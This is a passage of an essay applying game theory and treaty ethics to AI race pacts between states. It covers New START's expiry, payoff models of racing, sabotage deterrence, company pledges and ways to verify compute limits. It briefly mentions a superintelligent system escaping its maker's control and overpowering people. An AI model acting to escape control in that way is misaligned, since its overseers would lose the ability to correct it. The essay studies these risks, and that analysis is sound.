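By then the treaty had also become less attractive to Washington because it did not cover China. Putin proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year, but President Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a bad deal that Russia was "grossly" violating, and asked for a new one. Moscow declared that neither side was still bound. Neither government wronged the other merely by letting the treaty lapse, since a state cannot break a treaty that has run out.

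That month Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in offering further initiatives.

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war but contained no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). The White House said the three countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China has little reason to accept a limit now. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United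 States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

Experts told Reuters that each side could deploy hundreds of warheads above the old limit within a couple of years. Analysts also expect each side to find the other's intentions harder to judge, and perhaps to build more weapons because it assumes the worst. If so, losing inspections and data may matter more than losing the limit. Even in an assurance game, two states can end up in an arms race when neither can check what the other is doing.

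### Behaviour and duty

Japan gave notice of withdrawal because its breach would have been too big to hide. The Soviet Union, which could hide its laboratories, signed a treaty it did not mean to keep. These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot establish a rule, but they fit the view that governments pay close attention to what others can see and how they will respond.

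Evidence that a government complied because it had given its word is harder to find. The clearest evidence would be a state that could have cheated profitably, knew that nobody would find out, and refrained. Such restraint leaves hardly any trace, but defectors and graves may eventually reveal a secret breach, so the record of hidden conduct probably makes states look worse than they are. Even if an archive showed that a government had held back, the motive might have been habit, as with the roofer who did whatever was written in his diary.

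Governments' statements are not much better evidence of whether they believe they have a duty to keep treaties. The Soviet Union lied about Sverdlovsk, and the United States accused Russia of violations before it let New START expire. Both acted as if they needed an excuse or a cover story. A government that believed in the duty would act this way, but so would one that only knew that others believed in it.

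These numbers cannot show that the duty does not exist. Even if allies had kept only one defence pact in a hundred, the abandoned states might still have had a right to the help they were promised. Relying on such promises would be foolish at that rate, and Spinoza would say that the abandoned states had only themselves to blame. But Czechoslovakia's complaint against France in 1938 depended on what France had promised, and it would have been no weaker if most allies in France's position had also abandoned their partners.

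## Does shared fear of AI make keeping a pact the better choice?

The Montreal Protocol held because most governments had little to gain by breaking it. Supporters of a pact on advanced AI hope that fear will have the same effect, since a government that broke the pact could bring disaster on itself as well as on its rival. Fear can make keeping the pact the better choice, but only while each side thinks the danger is large compared with what it could gain by cheating, and expects the other to comply.

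### What a breach could win

Two states might agree not to build AI systems above a certain level of capability until they know how to control them. Their main worry would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that critics replied that each state would still do better to carry on developing it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that rejects this argument, summarises it as the claim that if one state doesn't build superintelligence, its rival will, and that would be worse.

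A state that secretly kept developing AI might gain only a temporary economic lead, or it might gain a decisive advantage and no longer need to fear its rival. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a decisive advantage would require the new system both to improve the state's military power too suddenly for others to keep up and to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

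### How much fear is enough?

The following illustration uses invented numbers and comes from none of the published models. Two states face the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, but if one or both race, there is a probability *c* of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 2, 2 | 0, 3(1 − *c*) |
| A breaks | 3(1 − *c*), 0 | 1 − *c*, 1 − *c* |

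If B keeps the pact, A gets 2 by keeping it and 3(1 − *c*) by breaking it, so keeping is better only if *c* is above one-third. If B breaks the pact, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 − *c* by breaking it, so breaking is better unless disaster is certain.

At *c* = 1/2, breaking the pact alone is worth 1.5 and mutual breaking is worth 0.5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If A thinks B will keep the pact with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 2*p* to A and breaking it is worth 1.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + *p*. A should therefore keep the pact only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. At *c* = 0.8, the threshold falls to one in eight. Fear removes the reason to cheat a partner who is keeping the pact, but a state that expects its partner to cheat still has reason to race.

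The result also depends on how much a successful breach is worth, which in this example is 1.5 times as much as the pact. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats 1.5 as a reasonable upper figure, assuming that states care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. If states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, the figure would be between 2 and 10. At 10, a successful breach would be worth 20 in the table, and keeping the pact would be better only if the risk of disaster exceeded 90 per cent.

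On the other hand, a disaster that killed everyone would be worse than defeat. If such a disaster is worth −30 instead of 0, and the prize for breaking the pact alone is *T*, then breaking it against a partner who keeps it is worth *T*(1 − *c*) − 30*c*. Keeping the pact is better when *c* is above (*T* − 2)/(*T* + 30).

| Prize for breaking alone (*T*) | Risk needed if disaster is as bad as defeat | Risk needed if disaster is worth −30 |
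|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 90% | 36% |
| 100 | 98% | 75% |

A government that thinks extinction is far worse than defeat can therefore prefer the pact even when the risk of extinction is quite low, if the prize for winning is modest.

### When the fear fades

Suppose researchers find better ways to control AI, and *c* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 with the original payoffs. A state that breaks the pact alone now gets 2.4, so each state does better to break it whatever the other does. If both break it, each gets 0.8. The advance in safety then leaves both worse off, because each got 2 while AI was more dangerous and the pact held.

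Mere optimism on one side can have the same effect. Suppose A thinks the risk is 20 per cent and B thinks it is 50 per cent. A will break the pact even if it is sure that B will keep it. If B knows what A believes, B expects the breach and does better to race too, since its payoff is then 0.5 instead of 0. B's fear no longer gives it a reason to keep the pact, even though B is as afraid as before.

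Governments act on the risk they perceive. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing its risks. Both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that risks which accumulate over time could make cooperation possible. Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that both countries perceive the same risks, so their model doesn't cover the case where only one becomes optimistic.

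Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is growing. They cite warnings from leading researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since. This is good evidence that governments take the risk more seriously than they used to. But a government sacrifices far less by founding an institute than by giving up a possible lead over its rival.

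A pact can survive progress in safety research if it allows AI to advance at the same pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. There is no risk as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety research does.

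In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever either firm is ahead of safety. Full speed is 1 and safety advances at speed *g*. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so racing is worth the risk to them only if this exceeds λ. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, racing is worth the risk only if λ is below 0.5.

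- If λ is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- If λ is above 1, which is (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unrestrained racing is not.

If safety research speeds up to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A lower hazard makes restraint harder to sustain, as in the illustration, but faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less by waiting for the research. States would lose this benefit if their pact set a permanent ceiling on capability.

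A pact may also come too late. In this model, even two evenly matched firms prefer to race if capabilities are already far enough beyond what safety research can handle, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

### From skimping on safety to agreeing to stop

The early models of AI races gave competitors no option to stop. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions, from 0 to 1, is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

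Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team then sets its precautions at half the maximum, and disaster follows half the time. With five such teams, disaster follows 80 per cent of the time. If each of the two teams instead valued the other's success at half its own, both would take full precautions.

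Surprisingly, the danger grows if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The chance of disaster rises from one half to two-thirds, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to stay in front. This does not show that inspections would harm a pact, because these teams learn how capable their rival is, not whether it is keeping an agreement, and they choose their precautions only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts.

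Armstrong and colleagues explained how competition makes developers less careful, but in their model somebody always builds the AI and a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between racing and pausing to make the technology safe. If a racing state wins, the assumed risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a catastrophe each state loses *C*, which can be greater than 1. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares in the benefits.

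Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, small advantages usually decide the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, the race is harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, small advantages usually decide the race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

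Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Below the lower threshold both race, and above the higher one each pauses whatever the other does. Unequal states can make different choices. Under the first row's conditions, if one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale and *C* is 2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other races because that is its only real chance of winning.

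The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. In the model, one state eventually wins even if both pause, so it supports a delay for safety better than a permanent ban. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. None of this invalidates the calculation, but the result depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would seem to governments compared with defeat.

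Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion. They accept for the sake of argument two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that well-informed states care above all about their survival. They argue that these assumptions imply a race is extremely dangerous for each state.

1. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the project before it was finished.
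2. A system that could overpower the world's armies would threaten its own maker if it escaped control, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. Whoever controlled the system could overpower everyone else in their own country, which could end democracy there.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

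In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint while the other races 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back if it thinks *p* is more than one-ninth. This is why they think verification need not be close to perfect. But they chose these payoffs to show the structure of the game, and a state that expected to survive all three dangers would value racing alone at much more than 2. The third danger may not worry a ruler who already faces few checks on his power and expects to control the system himself.

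Their own example shows how little it takes to reverse the result. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese domination and loss of control as equally fatal, so it builds. A pact that reduced the chance of a Chinese system to 5 per cent would make holding back the safer choice.

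### Once the other side is racing

Fear does much less to restrain a state that thinks its rival is about to succeed. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares deploying an AI first with letting a rival deploy it. In the model, the AI is safe with probability π, a disaster causes a loss of *D*, and deployment costs *I*. A leader who takes the whole prize *V* expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, while the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

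Suppose π is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. A state does better to lead than to follow once the prize exceeds 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 120. Between those figures, the state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by waiting. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the second figure to 1,020 but leaves the first at 20. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region" and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a state can avoid the disaster by holding its fire.

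Fear can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. If *D* is 100, deploying first reduces the state's expected loss from disaster by 10, which covers the cost of deployment. It would deploy first even if the system were worth nothing, just to stop its rival from doing so.

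Tan's cancellation depends on the rival deploying just as soon, and just as unsafely, whether or not the other state races. Roussel and colleagues allow a state's restraint to reduce the danger. Suppose, in the first illustration, that a disaster is worth −7 and its probability is 30 per cent if one state races but 50 per cent if both do. A state whose rival is racing then gets −2.1 on average by staying out and −3 by joining in, so it does better to stay out, even though it will probably lose the race. This holds only if its government fears the disaster much more than defeat and believes a second racer would make disaster considerably more likely.

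Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, while he describes one made during it. Both accounts can be right, because shared fear may lead two states to sign a pact and keep it while they trust each other, yet fail to restrain either state once that trust is gone.

### Is a decisive advantage the Foole's kingdom?

A state with a decisive advantage would be like the Foole's usurper, because its former partner could not punish it by refusing later agreements or by rearming. The stronger state could also do without confederates if machines replaced them.

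Breaking an AI pact would still be a worse gamble than the safe breach the Foole imagined, since a state that races to superintelligence may be destroyed by what it builds. Hobbes's warning that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel also applies, because the few people who controlled the system could turn it on the government that ordered the breach.

It is also far from certain that the advantage would be decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt it in *Against racing to AGI*. If AI improves gradually, other states can copy the leader's methods, steal its models or build their own, and its lead may last only a few years. The leader then has to live with rivals who remember the breach, so the repeated game gives it a reason to keep the pact. But even a small chance of a decisive advantage can tempt a government. A one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100 adds 10 to the expected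 value of a breach, five times what the pact is worth in the illustration.

Promising to share the prize would help only if the winner kept the promise. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the loser about 45 per cent of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. But the winner would have to hand over that share after gaining a decisive advantage, when its rival could no longer force it to. The promise would be a covenant in Hobbes's sense, with the stronger party performing last, so the Foole's question of whether to keep it would arise again.

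### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes stopping a breach before it succeeds. A state whose rival is approaching superintelligence is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. The state therefore has good reason to disable the rival's project, and each state, knowing this, has less reason to start one. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

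Sabotage could keep the pact the better choice even as fear fades. In the illustration with *c* at 0.2, suppose that the rival disables a secret project with probability *m*, and that each state then gets 1. Breaking the pact alone is worth 2.4(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 2.4 − 1.4*m*, which is less than the 2 from keeping it if *m* is above about 29 per cent.

A threat to attack a rival's project is more credible than a threat of pointless retaliation, because the attack can still prevent defeat. If the rival's success would leave a state with nothing, almost any chance of stopping it is worth taking. But if the state would still have a payoff of 0.6 after defeat, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of starting a ruinous war, it does better to let the project go ahead. Deterrence therefore works best where success would give the rival a decisive advantage, and a state that doubts this may not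 believe the threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but warn that it could lead to military escalation. They think it would become dangerously unstable if states learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would be left. They also think deterrence would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. A state that holds back because it fears sabotage is responding to an incentive, and would hold back whether or not it had signed a pact.

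### If the rival breaks out

Under Gauthier's 1994 test, a party should keep a commitment only if it will do at least as well as if it had never made one. Suppose *c* is 1/2 and A learns that B is certainly racing. Without a pact, both would have raced and A would have expected 0.5, but A gets 0 if it keeps the pact, so under the test it should not keep it.

In practice A won't be certain whether B is still keeping the pact. If A thinks the probability that B is keeping it is *p*, the expected payoff from keeping it too is 2*p*. Under the test, A should keep the pact as long as this payoff is at least 0.5, so *p* must be at least 25 per cent. A state that simply maximized its payoff would need *p* to be at least 50 per cent. Gauthier's agent is therefore slower to abandon a pact on ambiguous evidence.

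A constrained maximizer also keeps the pact after its fear has faded. At *c* = 0.2, a straightforward maximizer breaks the pact even if it is sure that B will keep it. Without a pact, both states would race and get 0.8 each, so under Gauthier's test A should keep the pact if *p* is at least 40 per cent. His theory would make a difference to an AI pact in this case, if governments reasoned as he recommends.

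However, the test may allow a state to break the pact if it is leading the race and confident of winning. Suppose A believes that without the pact it would have had a 90 per cent chance of winning outright, for a prize of 3, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Its expected payoff would have been 2.16 (0.9 × 0.8 × 3), more than the 2 it gets from the pact, so the test allows A to break the pact even if B has kept every term.

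The release may also come too late to help an honest state. If B already has a decisive advantage when A finds out, A is free to race but can no longer win. To avoid this, A would have to act on earlier, weaker evidence, and like Hobbes's sovereigns it would judge for itself whether its fear was just. If A is mistaken and starts racing, B will have good reason to race too.

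## What would hold an AI safety pact together in practice?

A state that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to start racing by mistake, or to discover a breach too late to respond. The United States and China exchanged several promises about AI in 2026, but announced no way to check those promises and no limit on how capable either side's systems may become.

### What the two governments promised

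Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). They agreed on its form in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's foreign ministry described the arrangement in much the same terms (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

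Whether that exchange took place depends on what the fact sheet meant. The Korea Times took it to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where they discussed AI on 19 November. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* had reported that a separate AI dialogue was scheduled for that month, and it is unclear whether officials held it. Officials did hold the first meeting of a new Board of Trade, by video on 13 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries were setting up (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

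After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump then announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

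Neither government announced any condition on these promises. A government that broke the promise to talk would face some embarrassment and lose the other side's goodwill. Each also has a good reason to use the incident channel. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents from one country getting into the other's infrastructure by accident, and asked how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack. A government in that position would want to be able to reach the other one. But it might prefer to hide an accident that exposed a secret project, and nobody has said publicly which incidents a government must report.

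The promise about military decisions would be easy to break. An outsider can't tell whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a machine order it, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Speed is also a temptation to break it, since waiting for a human takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. But no government wants to lose control of its own weapons, so both may keep people involved regardless of the promise.

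An unwritten promise can legally bind a state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but it does not deny legal force to unwritten ones. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties about Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that his answer bound Norway. A court would have more trouble with Shenzhen, because only one side has described a specific promise and it is unclear whether either meant to be legally bound.

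The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). A later president would still be bound by any legal duty, but would not inherit Trump's friendship with Xi.

### What the companies promised

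On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding."

If Trump is right, a company that quietly dismissed its auditor would wrong somebody, but it is hard to say whom. The president seems to have accepted the promises on the public's behalf, and a later president might release the companies without asking the public. Each company can appoint an auditor without waiting for its competitors. A breach would bring bad publicity and might anger the government, which buys the companies' products and controls their exports. It may also carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission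 has long pursued firms that break their published privacy promises and could try to treat safety promises the same way.

Two of these companies had already gone further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. They made these pledges to the public rather than to each other, so Anthropic could not release OpenAI from its pledge. This promise is easier to check than most, because a company would struggle to hide that it had expelled its evaluators. Coordinating the pace is much harder, because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

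A promise to slow down alone may not last. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause whenever its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures, but a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Making restraint conditional on others can be reasonable, and Gauthier's constrained maximizer does so too. But she restrains herself when she expects the others to cooperate, whereas Anthropic's condition is now that it is far enough ahead. If two companies are level and both follow Anthropic's rule, neither will pause, even if each is certain that the other would pause with it.

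Whether Anthropic broke a promise is debatable. Its policy always allowed changes with the board's approval, so the 2023 pledge may have been only a statement of the company's intentions at the time. If it was a promise to the public, Anthropic could not release itself from it, just as the roofer could not excuse himself from laying the felt. Either way, the immediate consequence was mainly criticism, such as an article in the newsletter Transformer headed "The end of voluntary pauses."

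### A treaty with terms for breach

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below most estimates for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. They would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify.

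Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip introduced in 2022, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. A rough calculation supports setting the threshold this low. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit, while a data centre with 100,000 of them would need about seven hours.

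The draft is much more specific about breach than anything governments have signed on AI. A party that suspects a violation can request an inspection at short notice. If anyone tries to build superintelligence, the other parties should normally begin with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort they may sabotage the project or attack it militarily, even in a state that never joined. A party may withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must help inspectors establish that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. This closes the gap left by the three months' notice in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a state could not use its notice period to prepare for a race.

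Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," according to CBS News.

### How good detection has to be

Verification does for states roughly what translucency does for Gauthier's agents, but inspectors detect what a state has done rather than what it is disposed to do. With good enough inspectors, therefore, even a straightforward maximizer will comply.

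The AI race example can show how good they have to be. As before, *c* is the probability that a race ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Suppose A breaks the pact while B keeps it, and that B catches the breach in time with probability *d*, after which both race. A then gets 3(1 − *c*) if B misses the breach and 1 − *c* if B catches it, which averages (1 − *c*)(3 − 2*d*). Keeping the pact is worth 2, so A does at least as well to keep it when

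2 ≥ (1 − *c*)(3 − 2*d*).

If *c* is 0.2, *d* must be at least 0.25. With no risk of disaster it must be at least 0.5. Replacing the 3 with a larger prize *T* gives the general condition

*d* ≥ [*T* − 2/(1 − *c*)]/(*T* − 1).

| Prize for an undetected breach (*T*) | Detection needed at *c* = 0 | At *c* = 0.2 | At *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | none |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
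| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When the prize for winning is modest, even quite poor inspectors can hold the pact together, and a little fear of disaster makes their job much easier. When the prize is large, inspectors have to be nearly perfect, and fear helps much less. So the pact depends heavily on what each government thinks winning would bring. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, using "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). A government that believes this is somewhere near the bottom of the table, where the prize is large.

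B has to catch the breach before A is too far ahead for B's response to matter. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any month. A one-year project then has a 46 per cent chance of being caught, and a two-year project has a 71 per cent chance. With a prize of 3 and no risk of disaster, the one-year project is only just worth trying and the two-year project is not. Keeping chips scarce or scattered slows cheating, so it can strengthen a pact as much as better inspectors can.

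False alarms weaken the pact because they reduce what a state gains by keeping it. Suppose there is no risk of disaster, but a mistaken accusation sets off a race with probability *f* even when both sides are honest. Keeping the pact is then worth 2 − *f*, and *d*, the probability of catching a breach, must be at least (1 + *f*)/2. If *f* is 0.3, inspectors need to catch 65 per cent of breaches, up from 50 per cent with no false alarms.

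### Ways of checking

**Counting chips.** Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes tracking those chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If an owner had diverted 1 per cent of its registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling would miss chips that were never registered, including those that changed hands before the register began.

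The United States already has trouble tracking its chip exports. AFP reported in November 2026 that alleged smuggling of advanced chips to China was under scrutiny. An inspector can also know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Because a company can rent computing power in another country without importing anything, the American government issued a rule that month to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

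Inspectors at a data centre can compare the hardware with what the owner declared, but they can't tell by looking whether the machines are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on. The developer would later have to show that the snapshots came from its declared training runs. Nobody has tried this between rival states, and a government might be able to tamper with the chips it holds.

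States could find each other's large data centres by monitoring power use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and grid records may show the demand. This method would miss small sites, since sixteen H100s use only about as much power as a row of houses. It also does not reveal what a site is doing.

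Network traffic can help inspectors tell whether chips are training a large model or answering questions. Chips that are training a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out comparatively little. Inspectors could therefore meter or limit the connections between groups of chips. It is uncertain how long this would work, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

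Whistleblowers could expose violations that counting chips would miss. An employee may know about a plan before anyone switches on a machine, or about a discovery that lets a developer do more with fewer chips. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in time, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. But people who fear the same security service do not decide independently, so the real chance could be lower. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff, yet it stayed largely hidden until a senior scientist defected.

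Several imperfect methods may be enough together. If five methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it 97 per cent of the time, which would just meet the requirement for a prize of 30. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, some based on chips or devices attached to them and others on personnel. They conclude that states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. The methods may also share weaknesses. For example, a hidden site with unregistered chips and its own power station could evade the chip count, the site inspections and the network meters, so that only whistleblowers could expose it.

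### Why a state may refuse inspection

Better verification can endanger the inspected state, a risk that the detection threshold leaves out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control has usually failed because inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and often no level of inspection does both. They found this conflict in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors needed to visit military and security sites to confirm that the government had no banned weapons. The same access could show Iraq's enemies where to strike, and information from the inspections reportedly helped American and British forces choose targets when they bombed the country in 1998.

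The conflict may be worse for AI because a trained model, unlike a missile, is a file that somebody can copy and take away. An inspector may also learn a method that saves a rival months of work. And if each state deters the other by threatening to sabotage its projects, an accurate list of a state's data centres would also help its rival choose targets.

In the race example, when there is no risk of disaster, the pact is worth 2 to each state and racing is worth 1. A state will therefore refuse any inspection that would make it lose more than 1 through exposed secrets and added danger, even if that inspection would make everyone comply. At *c* = 0.5, racing is worth only 0.5, so a state would accept a loss of up to 1.5. Fear of disaster therefore reduces the inspection states need and increases the inspection they will tolerate. A state that expects to win the race has less to gain from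 the pact and more secrets to lose. Trump expressed the leader's view in September, in remarks that CBS News quoted: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The plans announced so far avoid this difficulty by requiring little. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, which would let each choose what to show. A stronger pact would need methods that let inspectors check compliance without learning anything else. Researchers in nuclear disarmament have worked on devices that confirm an object is a warhead without revealing its design. A similar device on an AI chip might report only whether a training run exceeded the limit.

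Both sides would have to trust that the device had no hidden function. They could build many copies together, and each side could then pick some at random to take apart before installing the rest. Nobody has tested whether such a device would resist tampering by a government that has it in its own building for months.

### Which parts create a duty

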